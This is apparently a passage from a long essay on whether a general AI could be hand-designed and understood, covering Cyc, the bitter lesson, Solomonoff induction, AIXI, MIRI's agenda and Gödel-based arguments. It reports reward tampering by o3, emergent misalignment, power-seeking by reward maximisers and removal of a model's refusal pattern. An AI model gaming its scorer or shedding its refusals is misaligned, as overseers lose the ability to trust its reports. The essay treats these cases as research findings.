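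The claim that the code would be too long to follow has much less support. Cyc has fewer facts than the Linux kernel has lines of code, a person can read each fact separately, and every conclusion comes with the steps that led to it. But nobody can foresee everything the facts imply together, since a single step of reasoning from all of them could produce tens of billions of conclusions. The journalist Clive Thompson reported in 2001 that Cyc had once inferred that a melted bronze statue was still a statue. Its facts included that bronze is still bronze when it melts, but not that a statue has to keep its shape. The staff hadn't predicted the mistake, but they could find its cause and add the missing fact. A similar mistake in a neural network is much harder to trace to particular weights. However, Cyc was not a general intelligence, and a much more capable system might give explanations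 too long for anyone to check.

### The bitter lesson

Cyc fits a pattern that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), sees in seventy years of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he observes that researchers keep building their own knowledge into their systems. This helps at first and is satisfying, but then progress stalls, and a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes these systems. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. If the price halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years and about a thousand times as much after twenty. Researchers who plan only for the length of one project tend to ignore this and work on the knowledge instead.

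He gives four main cases. In chess, most researchers wanted programs that used a human understanding of the game, but IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by searching ahead through enormous numbers of moves. In Go, researchers also tried to use knowledge of the game to avoid search, but they succeeded only about twenty years later, with programs that searched and also learned, by playing against themselves, which positions were good. In speech recognition, some entrants to a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, used what people knew about words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unseen states and estimate from recordings how likely each state is to follow another. These statistical methods won, and neural networks later replaced them. In computer vision, researchers used to write programs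 that looked for edges or for shapes built from cylinders, but neural networks now learn what to look for.

The chess case differs from the others because Deep Blue was largely designed. It searched through moves during a game, but people had written the search procedure and the formula for scoring positions. The formula covered about 8,000 features of a position, and people had set most of its numbers by hand. The case therefore supports Sutton's point about computation, but it also shows that people can write a program that beats the best human at a difficult task. Learning overtook hand design in chess only later. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, relied on a hand-written scoring formula alone until 2020, when its developers added a small neural network. They have since removed the formula.

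The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson*, that the successful methods Sutton cited contained plenty of human design. His main example is the convolutional network, long the standard design for recognising objects in photographs. Its designers knew that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, so they made the network apply the same small grid of weights at every position. A network that has learned to detect an ear in one corner can therefore detect ears everywhere. A three-by-three grid has nine weights. Connecting every pixel of a 224-by-224 image to every point of an output the same size, with a separate weight for each connection, would take 2.5 billion.

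Brooks also argues that learning only moves the human work elsewhere. He discusses a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know stop signs are red and can judge the colour of a surface in different kinds of light. Engineers could write that ability into the network, or they could collect and label enough pictures for the network to learn it. In Brooks's view, labelling the pictures builds knowledge in just as much. He adds that people must also choose the network's structure and training, and pay for the electricity and chips.

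Brooks is right that no successful system learned from nothing, but convolution is a weaker example now than when he wrote. In 2020, researchers at Google tested networks with much less built-in knowledge about images. These did somewhat worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures, and as well or better when trained on 300 million. The human design had been making up for a shortage of data, much as Sutton would expect. Even where people still design parts of the system, training supplies most of what it needs. Convolution determines where the network reuses its weights, but training sets their values. People label the pictures that show a stop sign, but the network has to learn how to recognise one. The claim that "only search can produce a general intelligence" means that the automatic part is indispensable, not that people contribute nothing, so Brooks's examples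 are compatible with it.

### What has worked and what is possible

Sutton's pattern shows which methods won, but the methods that lost could still be possible. Once learning was ahead, most of the money and talent went to it, so nobody knows how far the same effort would have taken hand-written systems. Sutton also makes a stronger claim, that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about things like space, objects and symmetries. His cases don't establish this. When a learned edge detector beats a hand-written one, a good enough description may still exist that researchers had not yet found.

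The choice of cases also matters. People don't know how they see or understand speech, so they have little to write down. When people can say exactly how to do something, such as calculate a payroll or find the shortest route on a map, programmers still write out the method and have no reason to train a network. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods with more computation keep doing better, but asks which problems they suit. A general intelligence would presumably have to deal with both the problems that suit these methods and those that don't.

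These cases and Cyc give the most support to the claim that only search can produce a general intelligence. They support it as a forecast, not a proof. A general intelligence needs abilities like recognising objects and following speech, and learned systems are far better than designed ones at these. The evidence that people cannot write a general intelligence directly is weaker, because it comes mainly from one large attempt by a team of about fifty. The claim that people could not understand one has hardly any support. Cyc was much easier to understand than the networks that overtook it, and Sutton's cases concern how well methods perform, not how easy their results are to understand.

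### Ways out of the dilemma

The dilemma holds only if nobody can read what a machine has learned. But a learning procedure could store its results in a format that people chose in advance, such as sentences in Cyc's language. Language models make this more practical than it was in 1984, since a model could draft the facts and people could check them. At a minute each, checking 30 million facts would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 person-years, an eighth of the work that went into Cyc. Lenat and Marcus propose combining the two kinds of system so that each checks the other.

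A known format helps only if people also know what the entries mean. Suppose a program learned a diagram of causes and effects with a billion numbered nodes, and one entry recorded that node 4,812,077 affects node 977,310 with a strength of 0.034. People would understand the format, but they would learn no more from the entry than from a weight in a neural network. The dilemma doesn't settle whether readable formats stay readable at that size, which depends on the particular system.

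A machine can also look facts up. Cyc gets most of its specific facts from databases and the internet, and a designed system that could read encyclopedias, which people have already written, would not need their contents in its code. But encyclopedias leave out what every reader already knows, and a machine needs that knowledge to read them, which is why Lenat started Cyc. Looking things up therefore reduces the number of facts that have to be in the machine but doesn't avoid the dilemma.

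Animals suggest a different reply, because they do not learn everything they can do. A foal walks within hours of birth, and a spider hunts without being taught. A commenter on Brooks's post pointed out that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to encode the structure of animal brains in genes. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour is innate in this way, and that AI researchers overrate learning because they overlook this. If so, a machine might also start with much of its competence built in.

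But the genome cannot contain a wiring diagram of the human brain. It has about three billion letters, each one of four, so it holds about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes about 37 bits, since 2³⁷ is a little over 100 billion. A list of all the connections would therefore take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its list would take some 60,000 bits and fit easily into its genome of about 200 million bits. In humans, the genes must instead supply rules for growing a brain, such as that cells of one type connect to nearby cells of another type, and leave the rest to chance and experience. People certainly learn everyday facts, such as that tyres are usually black.

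Innate abilities show that a system can be competent without learning much in its own lifetime. They don't show that it can be competent without search, since the genes behind those abilities came from evolution, which is a search. They also don't show that people could write such abilities by hand. But the human genome is less than one eightieth the size of Olmo 3's weights file, and it is enough to produce a general intelligence, given a living cell and a world to learn from. Biologists can read the whole genome but still can't explain how it does this. Some researchers hope to write something that plays the same role in a machine and that people do understand.

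## A short design that learns the rest

The programs that train language models already leave the knowledge to be learned. But the 8,300 lines of nanochat, one such program, specify only how training adjusts the weights. Training also determines how the finished model forms beliefs and chooses what to do. Some researchers want people to write a short core that determines how the system learns and decides, whatever it later learns. People might never read everything such a machine knew, but they would know how it used its knowledge.

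Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such a core exists, at least in theory. He expects any model of human intelligence to be messy, but claims that ideal rational behaviour has a complete and simple definition. Simple rules can have rich consequences. Repeating z → z² + c draws an endlessly detailed fractal, and chemistry follows from the compact theory of quantum electrodynamics. He thinks early AI went wrong by building on logical deduction, so his own theory starts from prediction instead.

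### Predicting with every program at once

Ray Solomonoff published the theory of prediction in 1964. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) introduces the problem with the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. Most people expect 9 next, because they see odd numbers. But the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) gives the same four numbers and then 33, so the data cannot rule it out. People prefer the odd-number rule because it is simpler, and Solomonoff found a way to quantify that preference.

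He combined it with Bayes' rule for revising probabilities. A reasoner multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed result under that hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. In Legg's example, a coin is double-tailed, fair or double-headed, each with a prior of 1/3, and it lands heads four times. The probability of this result under the three hypotheses is 0, 1/16 and 1, respectively. Rescaling gives the hypotheses probabilities of 0, 1/17 and 16/17. The chance of another head is then 1/17 × 1/2 + 16/17 = 33/34.

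Bayes' rule doesn't supply the priors. Solomonoff's formula does:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p for which the output of U begins with x

Here x is the string of zeros and ones seen so far, U is a universal machine (a computer that can run any program), and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Someone who wrote a program by tossing a coin for each bit would produce p with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)). So M(x) is the chance that a random program prints something beginning with x. The prediction that the next bit is 1 has probability M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added. (Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than one, which rescaling corrects.)

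A simple machine might have only two hypotheses. One is a three-bit "copy" instruction followed by the bits to print, which fits any sequence but gets one bit longer with each bit printed. The other is a ten-bit program that prints 1 for ever. After four 1s, the copying program is 7 bits long, so the weights are 1/128 and 1/1,024. Copying outweighs the other program by 8 to 1, and the predicted chance of another 1 is 5/9. After ten 1s, the copying program is 13 bits long, the other program outweighs it by 8 to 1, and the chance of another 1 is 17/18. The machine at first treats the sequence as random, then favours the pattern once that is the shorter explanation.

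Solomonoff proved that when the mixture includes every program, its predictions become accurate quickly. Suppose that a computable process, possibly a random one, generates the sequence, and that the shortest description of the process is K bits long. The squared gaps between the predicted and true probabilities at each step have an expected total of at most about 0.35K over an infinite sequence. If K is 1,000, the expected total is at most 347, so the prediction can be wrong by a tenth or more only about 35,000 times on average. The proof works because the mixture includes the true process from the start, with a weight of at least 2^(−K), and each observation that favours that process over its rivals raises its weight.

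Nobody can run this predictor. Calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs will eventually print x, and a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print x later or never. Running all programs for longer and longer gives an estimate of M(x) that only rises towards the true value, but nobody can tell how far away it is. A prediction is one such estimate divided by another, so running the programs for longer can make it temporarily less accurate.

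A cleverer method would not remove the difficulty, because every predictor that people can use will miss some patterns. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can write a program that runs the predictor at each step and then prints whichever bit it rated no more likely than the other. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

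### From predicting to acting

Hutter extended the theory to an agent, called AIXI, that acts as well as predicts. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It chooses the action at step t by the formula:

aₜ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ) × ξ(eₜ…eₘ | h, aₜ…aₘ)

- a is an action, e a percept, and r the reward contained in that percept.
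- h is the history of all actions and percepts so far.
- m is the last step the agent looks ahead to. The full definition lets m grow without limit.
- γ is a discount, a number that says how much a reward at that step counts.
- ξ is the probability of the future percepts, given the history and the actions. It starts by giving every environment that a program can simulate a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of the environment's shortest description, and revises the weights by Bayes' rule.
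- Each "max" picks the best action at a step and each Σ adds up over the percepts that might follow it, in the order in which they would happen. "Arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum.

AIXI considers every course of events, weights each by its probability, and takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will keep choosing well. A chess program also assumes that it will make the best choice at each of its future moves, but it works with one known set of rules, while AIXI considers every set of rules that a program can express.

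By the earlier grades of understanding, people understand this formula well. They can describe it, explain any choice it makes in terms of expected reward, and reconstruct it from the idea behind it. They cannot predict its choices, since nobody can compute them. What AIXI learns is also no easier to read than a neural network's weights, because it consists of weights on programs, and a program that accurately simulated a city would be long and have no comments. Nor is AIXI a counterexample to the claim that only search can produce a general intelligence, because it searches through every program and favours those that fit.

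### How much depends on the starting point

The length of a program depends on the choice of the universal machine U. This choice hardly matters for Kolmogorov complexity, but Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can be disastrous for an agent. Hutter had earlier claimed that the choice hardly matters for AIXI either, describing AIXI in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* as "a universal theory without adjustable parameters".

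Their main example is the "dogmatic prior". Suppose the agent has two buttons. The left one gives a steady reward of 0.02 and the right one gives 0.9. The agent's prior puts about 99% of the weight on a world where pressing the right button even once makes the reward 0 for ever, but everything else is as usual. The remaining 1% covers all other worlds. By the agent's estimate, pressing the right button is worth at most about 0.01, so it presses the left one. This teaches it nothing about the right button, because the left button behaves the same way in the feared world as in the others. The agent keeps pressing the left button for ever and predicts the results very well.

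A prior like this comes from a universal machine that looks almost normal. In the example, any program for an ordinary machine needs at most seven extra bits to run on the bad one. This makes no serious difference to a predictor, because it sees the next bit whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions.

Leike and Hutter proved that for any behaviour a program can produce, some prior makes AIXI follow it as closely as one likes. They also showed that AIXI's proven Pareto optimality does not distinguish it from any other agent. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. When the environments include all computable ones, every agent meets this standard, even one that does nothing, because some environment rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes anything else. Leike and Hutter concluded that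 AIXI is a theory of intelligence only relative to the choice of machine.

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives this as the way to alleviate the problem. But exploring can do permanent harm. Legg describes a world with two unmarked doors, one leading to plentiful reward and the other to none, with no way back from either. No general agent can reliably choose the right door, and one that insists on exploring may go through the wrong one. Leike and Hutter note that the exploring agent with the best guarantee has to take actions that it rates as very probably harmful or dangerous.

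AIXI is flawed even as an ideal to approach gradually. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program can produce a series of provisional answers that always settles on AIXI's action. Part of the trouble is that no calculation can be sure of establishing that two actions are equally good. Such a series does exist if the agent accepts an action within a small margin of the best and the definition handles the endless future slightly differently, though nobody can tell when the series has settled.

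Hutter reports that a practical program based on AIXI learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. These are small games, and Legg had written four years earlier that no method derived from the theory had entered mainstream use. Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal gives much guidance, because any predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's under some choice of universal machine and time limit. Engineers still have to decide for themselves which patterns their system should find easily.

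Still, the dogmatic prior is a point in favour of understandable cores. Two people with pencil and paper found a serious failure in a machine that nobody has ever run, along with its cause and a partial fix, which nobody can do with a file of weights.

### Belief, decision and goals in separate parts

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he helped found in 2000, hoped to go much further in this direction. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky pointed out that engineers use machine-checked proofs to verify computer chips with millions of transistors. He suggested that an AI could check each change to its own code with similar rigour and so keep its goals through a very large number of changes. Whether a system can trust its own proofs is a separate problem involving Gödel's theorem.

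In MIRI's 2014 research agenda, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein compared the field to chess before 1950, the year Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly. It took another 47 years for a machine to beat the world champion. They wanted the equivalent of Shannon's description first. They treated what the system should believe, how it should decide, and what it should value as separate problems, each needing its own mathematical theory. They considered AIXI a useful start but inadequate, partly because it stands outside the world it models and cannot represent itself as a machine that someone might damage or switch off.

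AIXI's formula shows what separate parts would look like. The mixture ξ represents the beliefs, the alternating maxima and sums compute the decision, and the rewards r define the goal. People can change the goal without changing the rest. Cole Wyeth and Hutter do this in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which replaces the rewards with any continuous function of the agent's history. One reason to do so is that an agent built to maximise reward would arguably seek power over whoever hands out the rewards.

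A machine built along these lines would have to meet three conditions:

1. Beliefs, decisions and goals are in separate parts, so that people can examine or change one without disturbing the others.
2. The decision process is much shorter than the model of the world, so that people can read all of it.
3. People can state the goals in terms of concepts that the system has learned.

Present language models mostly don't keep beliefs and goals separate. The same weights determine what a model knows and how it behaves, and training aimed at one can change the other. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes. The model then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time on a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AIs should enslave humans. But there is also some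 evidence of separation. Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models and found that refusing harmful requests depended on a single pattern in each model's intermediate results. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing but kept nearly all their other abilities. So training sometimes produces separable parts, but researchers have to find them afterwards and can't count on them being there.

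The size of the decision process is harder to judge. A few lines of ordinary code pick each word from a language model's probabilities, but any planning of a proof or an argument happens in the weights. Chess shows how learning can take over a decision process that people had written out. Anian Ruoss and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million weights to reproduce Stockfish's judgements of positions from ten million games. It reached a grandmaster's rating in fast games against people on the internet, without any code for looking ahead. Anyone can read the code that Stockfish uses to look ahead, but whatever does that job in the network is somewhere among its weights. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer put some of the process into words, but they may leave out what settled the answer.

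In 2014, stating goals in terms of learned concepts looked like one of the hardest problems. AIXI's goals refer only to its percepts, so anyone who wanted it to make diamonds would have to define them by how they appear to its sensors, and account for cases like someone holding a photograph of a diamond up to the camera. MIRI's researchers also asked what would happen to a goal about carbon atoms if the system began to model the world in terms of protons and electrons. Language models have gone a long way towards solving this problem, since a person can say "diamond" and the model applies the word much as people do.

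But a model can understand a goal without pursuing it. In June 2025, the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes raised its score by tampering with the scoring program instead of doing the task. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted this, it answered no every time. MIRI's design would have had a part where the stated goal controlled the decision, whereas a language model's weights process the goal as more text.

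MIRI's own work produced theory. *Logical Induction*, published by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016, describes a procedure that gives sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, and proves that the procedure behaves well. It can in principle run on an ordinary computer, but it is far too slow to be practical. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would concentrate on policy and public communication because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time.

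### From a clean start to noise

Even if someone built clean, separate modules, they might not stay that way. In his May 2025 essay *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Cole Wyeth agrees that people could probably write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but he expects that it would then learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. If so, its designers would soon understand it about as poorly as people who train language models today understand theirs.

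Wyeth calls his essay intuitive speculation and gives several independent reasons. One is experience with neural networks, which start from simple code and become very complicated as they learn. Another is Legg's proof that a predictor able to learn all sequences up to some complexity must be about that complex itself. A third is that a perfectly compressed object looks like noise, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. If learning is a kind of compression, a mind full of knowledge should look random from outside.

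The argument from compression is weaker than it sounds. A compressed file looks random only to someone without the program that unpacks it, and a machine that uses its knowledge must have some way of unpacking it. Perfectly compressed knowledge is also slow to use, so a machine that has to answer quickly works better if its knowledge is stored in a bulkier form. The weights of language models are not perfectly compressed, so they are hard to read for other reasons. Engineers routinely cut each weight from 16 bits to 4, and the models work almost as well.

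Wyeth also cites a theorem that Manuel Blum proved in the 1960s. It shows that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one. A comment on the essay sketches how this can happen. The problem involves simulating a long list of programs, and a solver saves time by storing some of the results in advance. Eventually the list includes a program that never stops, though no proof of this exists. The slower solver has to keep running that program, while the faster one has stored the fact that it never stops. Each improvement therefore adds facts that nobody can justify. This illustrates how a system might improve by becoming less intelligible, but mathematicians constructed these problems to have no fastest program, and nothing shows that everyday tasks resemble them. The comment adds that there is a fastest program among those that people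 can prove correct.

Wyeth argues that an algorithm's safety depends on what it optimises, so a complicated algorithm may be about as safe as a simple one that optimises the same thing. Simplicity does not necessarily make an algorithm's real target clearer. The code for training a language model specifies exactly what it optimises, the accuracy of next-token predictions, but the trained model may optimise for something else that happened to score well. Researchers call this inner optimisation, and Wyeth suspects that the simplest algorithms for intelligence have it too. Solomonoff's predictor may be an example. Paul Christiano suggested in 2016 that some of its short programs would simulate universes with intelligent inhabitants, who might realise that a predictor was relying on their universe and try to influence its predictions. Researchers disagree about whether this would happen, but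 the possibility is not apparent from the predictor's one-line formula.

The best reply is that an understood core can rule out particular failures, whatever the system learns. A commenter on Wyeth's essay gives the example of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money and promises an astronomical payoff. If an agent puts no limit on how good an outcome can be, a big enough promise outweighs any doubt about the stranger's honesty. Limits built into the core prevent this. AIXI's rewards never exceed 1, so a promise it gives a one-in-a-billion chance of being true can add at most a billionth to the value of paying. This bound holds even if people can't interpret anything the agent has learned.

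The commenter claims only this. A safe system has to avoid every serious failure, and understanding a system may only mean knowing in advance how it will fail. Another commenter thinks a capable system could keep a transparent structure by combining small programs. This commenter also warns that very simple systems can behave unpredictably and that people who understand a system can make it more powerful. Wyeth thinks a deeper theory would probably lead to much safer algorithms, since people could then choose the target wisely, but he objects to treating elegance as a kind of safety.

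### Attempts since 2025

Several researchers are still trying to build an understandable core, though most have dropped the idea of writing a whole agent. In *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (September 2025), Thane Ruthenis seeks a procedure that would produce a powerful model of the world that people can read, with no agent attached. The plan relies on the world having a natural structure of parts and levels that a good procedure would find and people would recognise. Otherwise, the result could be as hard to read as the billion numbered nodes in the previous section. Ruthenis sets out problems to solve and offers money for criticism, but he doesn't describe a working system.

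Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, also wants to remove the goals. The "Scientist AI" that he and his colleagues proposed in February 2025 has one part that generates theories about the world and another that uses them to answer questions, with probabilities attached. Neither part is meant to have goals. In June 2025, he started a non-profit, LawZero, with about $30 million to develop it. The proposal keeps belief apart from decision by leaving most decisions to people. But both parts would be neural networks, so training would still have to produce that separation.

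*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a design that requires people to understand less. A learned system that nobody understands can propose plans, and a checker accepts a plan only with a proof that it meets a statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The proof relies on a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and that model could leave something out, as the requirements for the Ariane module did. The British research agency ARIA put £59 million into a similar programme.

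The most concrete results come from researchers who have language models write world-models as ordinary code. Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues (2025) did this for two Atari games, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, in a system called PoE-World. From a short stretch of play, the language model writes many small programs, each of which covers one regularity, such as what happens to the player next to a ladder. The system then learns how much weight to give each program and combines their predictions. An agent that planned with the combined model could cope with new levels of the games. The result has much of the structure that MIRI wanted, because anyone who can program can read the small programs one at a time, and people wrote the separate planning code. But an Atari game has only a few dozen kinds of object, far fewer than the real world.

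## Gödel's theorem and machines as capable as their makers

Anyone who can program can check PoE-World's small programs one at a time, but checking them does not prove the whole system reasons correctly. In 1931, Kurt Gödel published two theorems about the limits of proof. People have used them to argue that no machine can equal a human mathematician, or that nobody could certify such a machine.

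### What Gödel proved

Gödel's theorems concern formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. A computer can check whether a supposed proof follows the rules. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In an inconsistent system, every statement can be proved, because the ordinary rules of logic allow any statement to be derived from a contradiction.

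According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the first theorem shows that every consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic has statements in its own language that it can neither prove nor disprove. The arithmetic required is little more than the basic rules for adding and multiplying whole numbers, but all the conditions matter. A system with addition and no multiplication can settle every statement in its language. So could a system that had every truth of arithmetic as an axiom, but no computer could check its proofs, because no procedure can determine which arithmetical statements are true.

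Gödel's proof turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Each symbol gets a code, and the codes in a formula become the exponents of successive prime numbers. If "0" has code 1 and "=" has code 2, the formula 0=0 becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹, or 90. Factorising 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number in a similar way. "Number n encodes a proof of formula number m" is therefore a relation between two numbers, like "n is a multiple of m", and the system can verify each case by calculation.

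Gödel then constructed a formula G which is true exactly when no number encodes a proof of G. If the system proves G, some number encodes that proof. The system can verify this, so it can prove that such a number exists. But that is the negation of G, so the system is inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which means G is true.

Suppose instead that the system proves the negation of G. It then proves that some number encodes a proof of G, although it can also prove, for each individual number, that it does not. This is not quite a contradiction, so Gödel also had to assume that the system has no defect of this kind, a condition called ω-consistency. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency alone is enough.

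The second theorem is that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. It needs slightly more arithmetic, and Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, has enough. Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel's theorems*, explains that the proof carries out the first half of the argument above inside the system. The system can therefore prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove that it is consistent, it would prove G, and only an inconsistent system does that. (A proof of its own consistency would be worth little in any case, since an inconsistent system can prove that too.)

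Neither theorem produces a truth that nobody can prove. Anyone who trusts the system can add G as an axiom. The larger system proves G in one line, but it has an unprovable sentence of its own.

### Outrunning every machine

The philosopher John Lucas thought that the first theorem refutes the idea that minds are machines. The argument of Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, has three premises:

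1. A machine that produces mathematical truths corresponds to a formal system, and the statements it can produce are that system's theorems.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a true sentence G that it cannot produce.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.

If Lucas were right, no machine could do everything a mathematician can. This would apply to learned systems as well as designed ones, because a neural network running on a computer is still a program. His argument would therefore not show that search can succeed where design fails.

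The weak premise is that a mathematician can see that G is true. Paul Benacerraf (1967), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, imagines a machine named Maud. Gödel's reasoning shows that if Maud is consistent, then Maud's G is true, and Maud can prove this conditional too. To assert G outright, Lucas has to know that Maud is consistent. Hilary Putnam had already made this objection in 1960. It has less force against a simple system like Peano arithmetic, which most mathematicians are confident is consistent. But Maud is supposed to be able to prove everything a mathematician can. To know that Maud is consistent, Lucas would have to know that all his own mathematical reasoning will never lead to a contradiction.

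Logicians have a mixed record of judging whether their own axioms are consistent. In 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege that the axioms Frege had chosen as a foundation for arithmetic led to a contradiction. In 1935, Rosser helped find a contradiction in a system by Alonzo Church, and in 1942 he found one in a system by Willard Quine. Frege, Church and Quine were among the best logicians of their time, and each had thought his axioms were consistent.

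Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, and that people must assume they are consistent for thought to be possible. But people can assume they are consistent without knowing that they are, and a machine could also withdraw a statement after finding a contradiction.

In *Satan stultified*, a reply to Benacerraf, Lucas (1968) described his argument as a recipe for refuting any particular machine that someone proposes. The recipe requires a specified machine, so it doesn't work against someone who holds that Lucas is equivalent to some machine without claiming to know which. Benacerraf had also pointed out that the person proposing machines is only human. Even if Lucas could find a flaw in every machine that people can describe, there might be others that they can't describe.

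The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that human understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate. He gave two replies to the objection about consistency. First, he argued that mathematicians make errors but can recognise them by their own standards, so he considered only results that they regard as unassailable. Second, he denied that these standards could come from a procedure too complicated for anyone to recognise as sound, because he held that every proof breaks down into simple, obvious steps.

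The steps of a proof may be obvious, but the process in the brain that makes them seem obvious need not be simple. A child can tell at once that "the cat sat on the mat" is good English, but linguists have still not written down all the rules the child is following. People could likewise apply strict standards of proof without being able to describe the mechanism they use to do it.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found a second and more interesting argument in Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*. It does not require anyone to check that a particular machine is sound (that everything it proves is true). Suppose a mathematician knows that her own reasoning is sound. If she assumes that she is equivalent to some formal system F, she can conclude that F is sound and stays sound when she adds the statement "I am F" as an axiom. She can therefore see that the Gödel sentence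 of this enlarged system is true. But the enlarged system covers everything she can conclude from her assumption, and it cannot prove that sentence. Penrose infers that she is not equivalent to any formal system.

Chalmers traced the fault to the premise that she knows her own reasoning to be sound. That premise leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not she is a machine. Benacerraf had given a short version of this argument in the appendix to his paper, using a sentence K that is true exactly when she cannot prove K. If she could prove K, then K would be true, since she proves only truths, and so she could not prove it. Therefore she cannot prove K, which means that K is true. But she can follow this reasoning, and it is a proof of K. In 2018 Peter Koellner examined Penrose's second argument within a theory of truth that avoids such paradoxes, and found that the argument failed there.

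### Machines that make mistakes

Alan Turing addressed this kind of argument in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, fourteen years before Lucas published it. *The Essential Turing* (2004) reprints the lecture. Turing knew that for certain logical systems, no machine can sort every formula correctly into provable and unprovable. A machine that never gives a wrong answer must therefore give no answer for some formulas. A mathematician faced with such a formula would look for new methods and, according to the argument, eventually decide whether it is provable.

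Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. Mathematicians make blunders when they try new methods, and other people overlook the blunders and let them try again. Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", but he argued that the theorems do not limit how intelligent a machine can be if it, too, may give an occasional wrong answer.

In the same lecture, he described machines that learn. Until then, users had given computers only jobs that they had thought out in detail and understood in principle. But a machine could start with instructions that sometimes modify themselves. After a while they might have changed beyond recognition and still do worthwhile calculations, perhaps much more efficiently than before. Turing compared such a machine to a pupil who has learned a lot from his master and added much more by his own work. He thought it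 would need contact with people to adapt to their standards, and that chess might be a good place to start. (He returned to learning machines in 1950.)

Learning alone does not exempt a machine from Gödel's theorem. A learning procedure with a fixed set of training data is one program, and if that program produced only arithmetical truths, it would miss some. A fallible machine is exempt, because the theorem does not limit what an inconsistent collection of statements can include. The same is true of a hand-written program that sometimes guesses, so Turing's remark does not favour learned systems over designed ones. It does mean that people cannot assume a statement is true merely because a capable machine produced it. They have to judge the machine by its record or check its work.

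### A machine that nobody could certify

Benacerraf also asked what Gödel's theorems do show about minds. He considered a mathematician and a machine W that meet three conditions:

- She can prove that W is able to do basic arithmetic.
- She can prove that everything W can prove, she can prove too.
- W can prove everything that she can.

She proves only truths, so her results are consistent, and she has just proved that they are. By the second condition, she can also prove that W is consistent. The first condition lets her express this as the arithmetical formula in Gödel's second theorem. By the third condition, W can prove this formula too. But then W can prove its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and since she can prove everything W can, so is she. Therefore, no machine can meet all three conditions.

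Lucas would conclude that W cannot prove everything she can, but Benacerraf points out that she might instead be unable to prove one of the other two conditions. Some machine may match her exactly, although she cannot establish which one. Even with a copy of her own program, she could not prove both that it does arithmetic and that she can prove all its results. Benacerraf joked that if he is a Turing machine, his nature prevents him from obeying "know thyself". She would also need to see the program to know which consistency formula to write, because watching a sealed box print theorems would not tell her.

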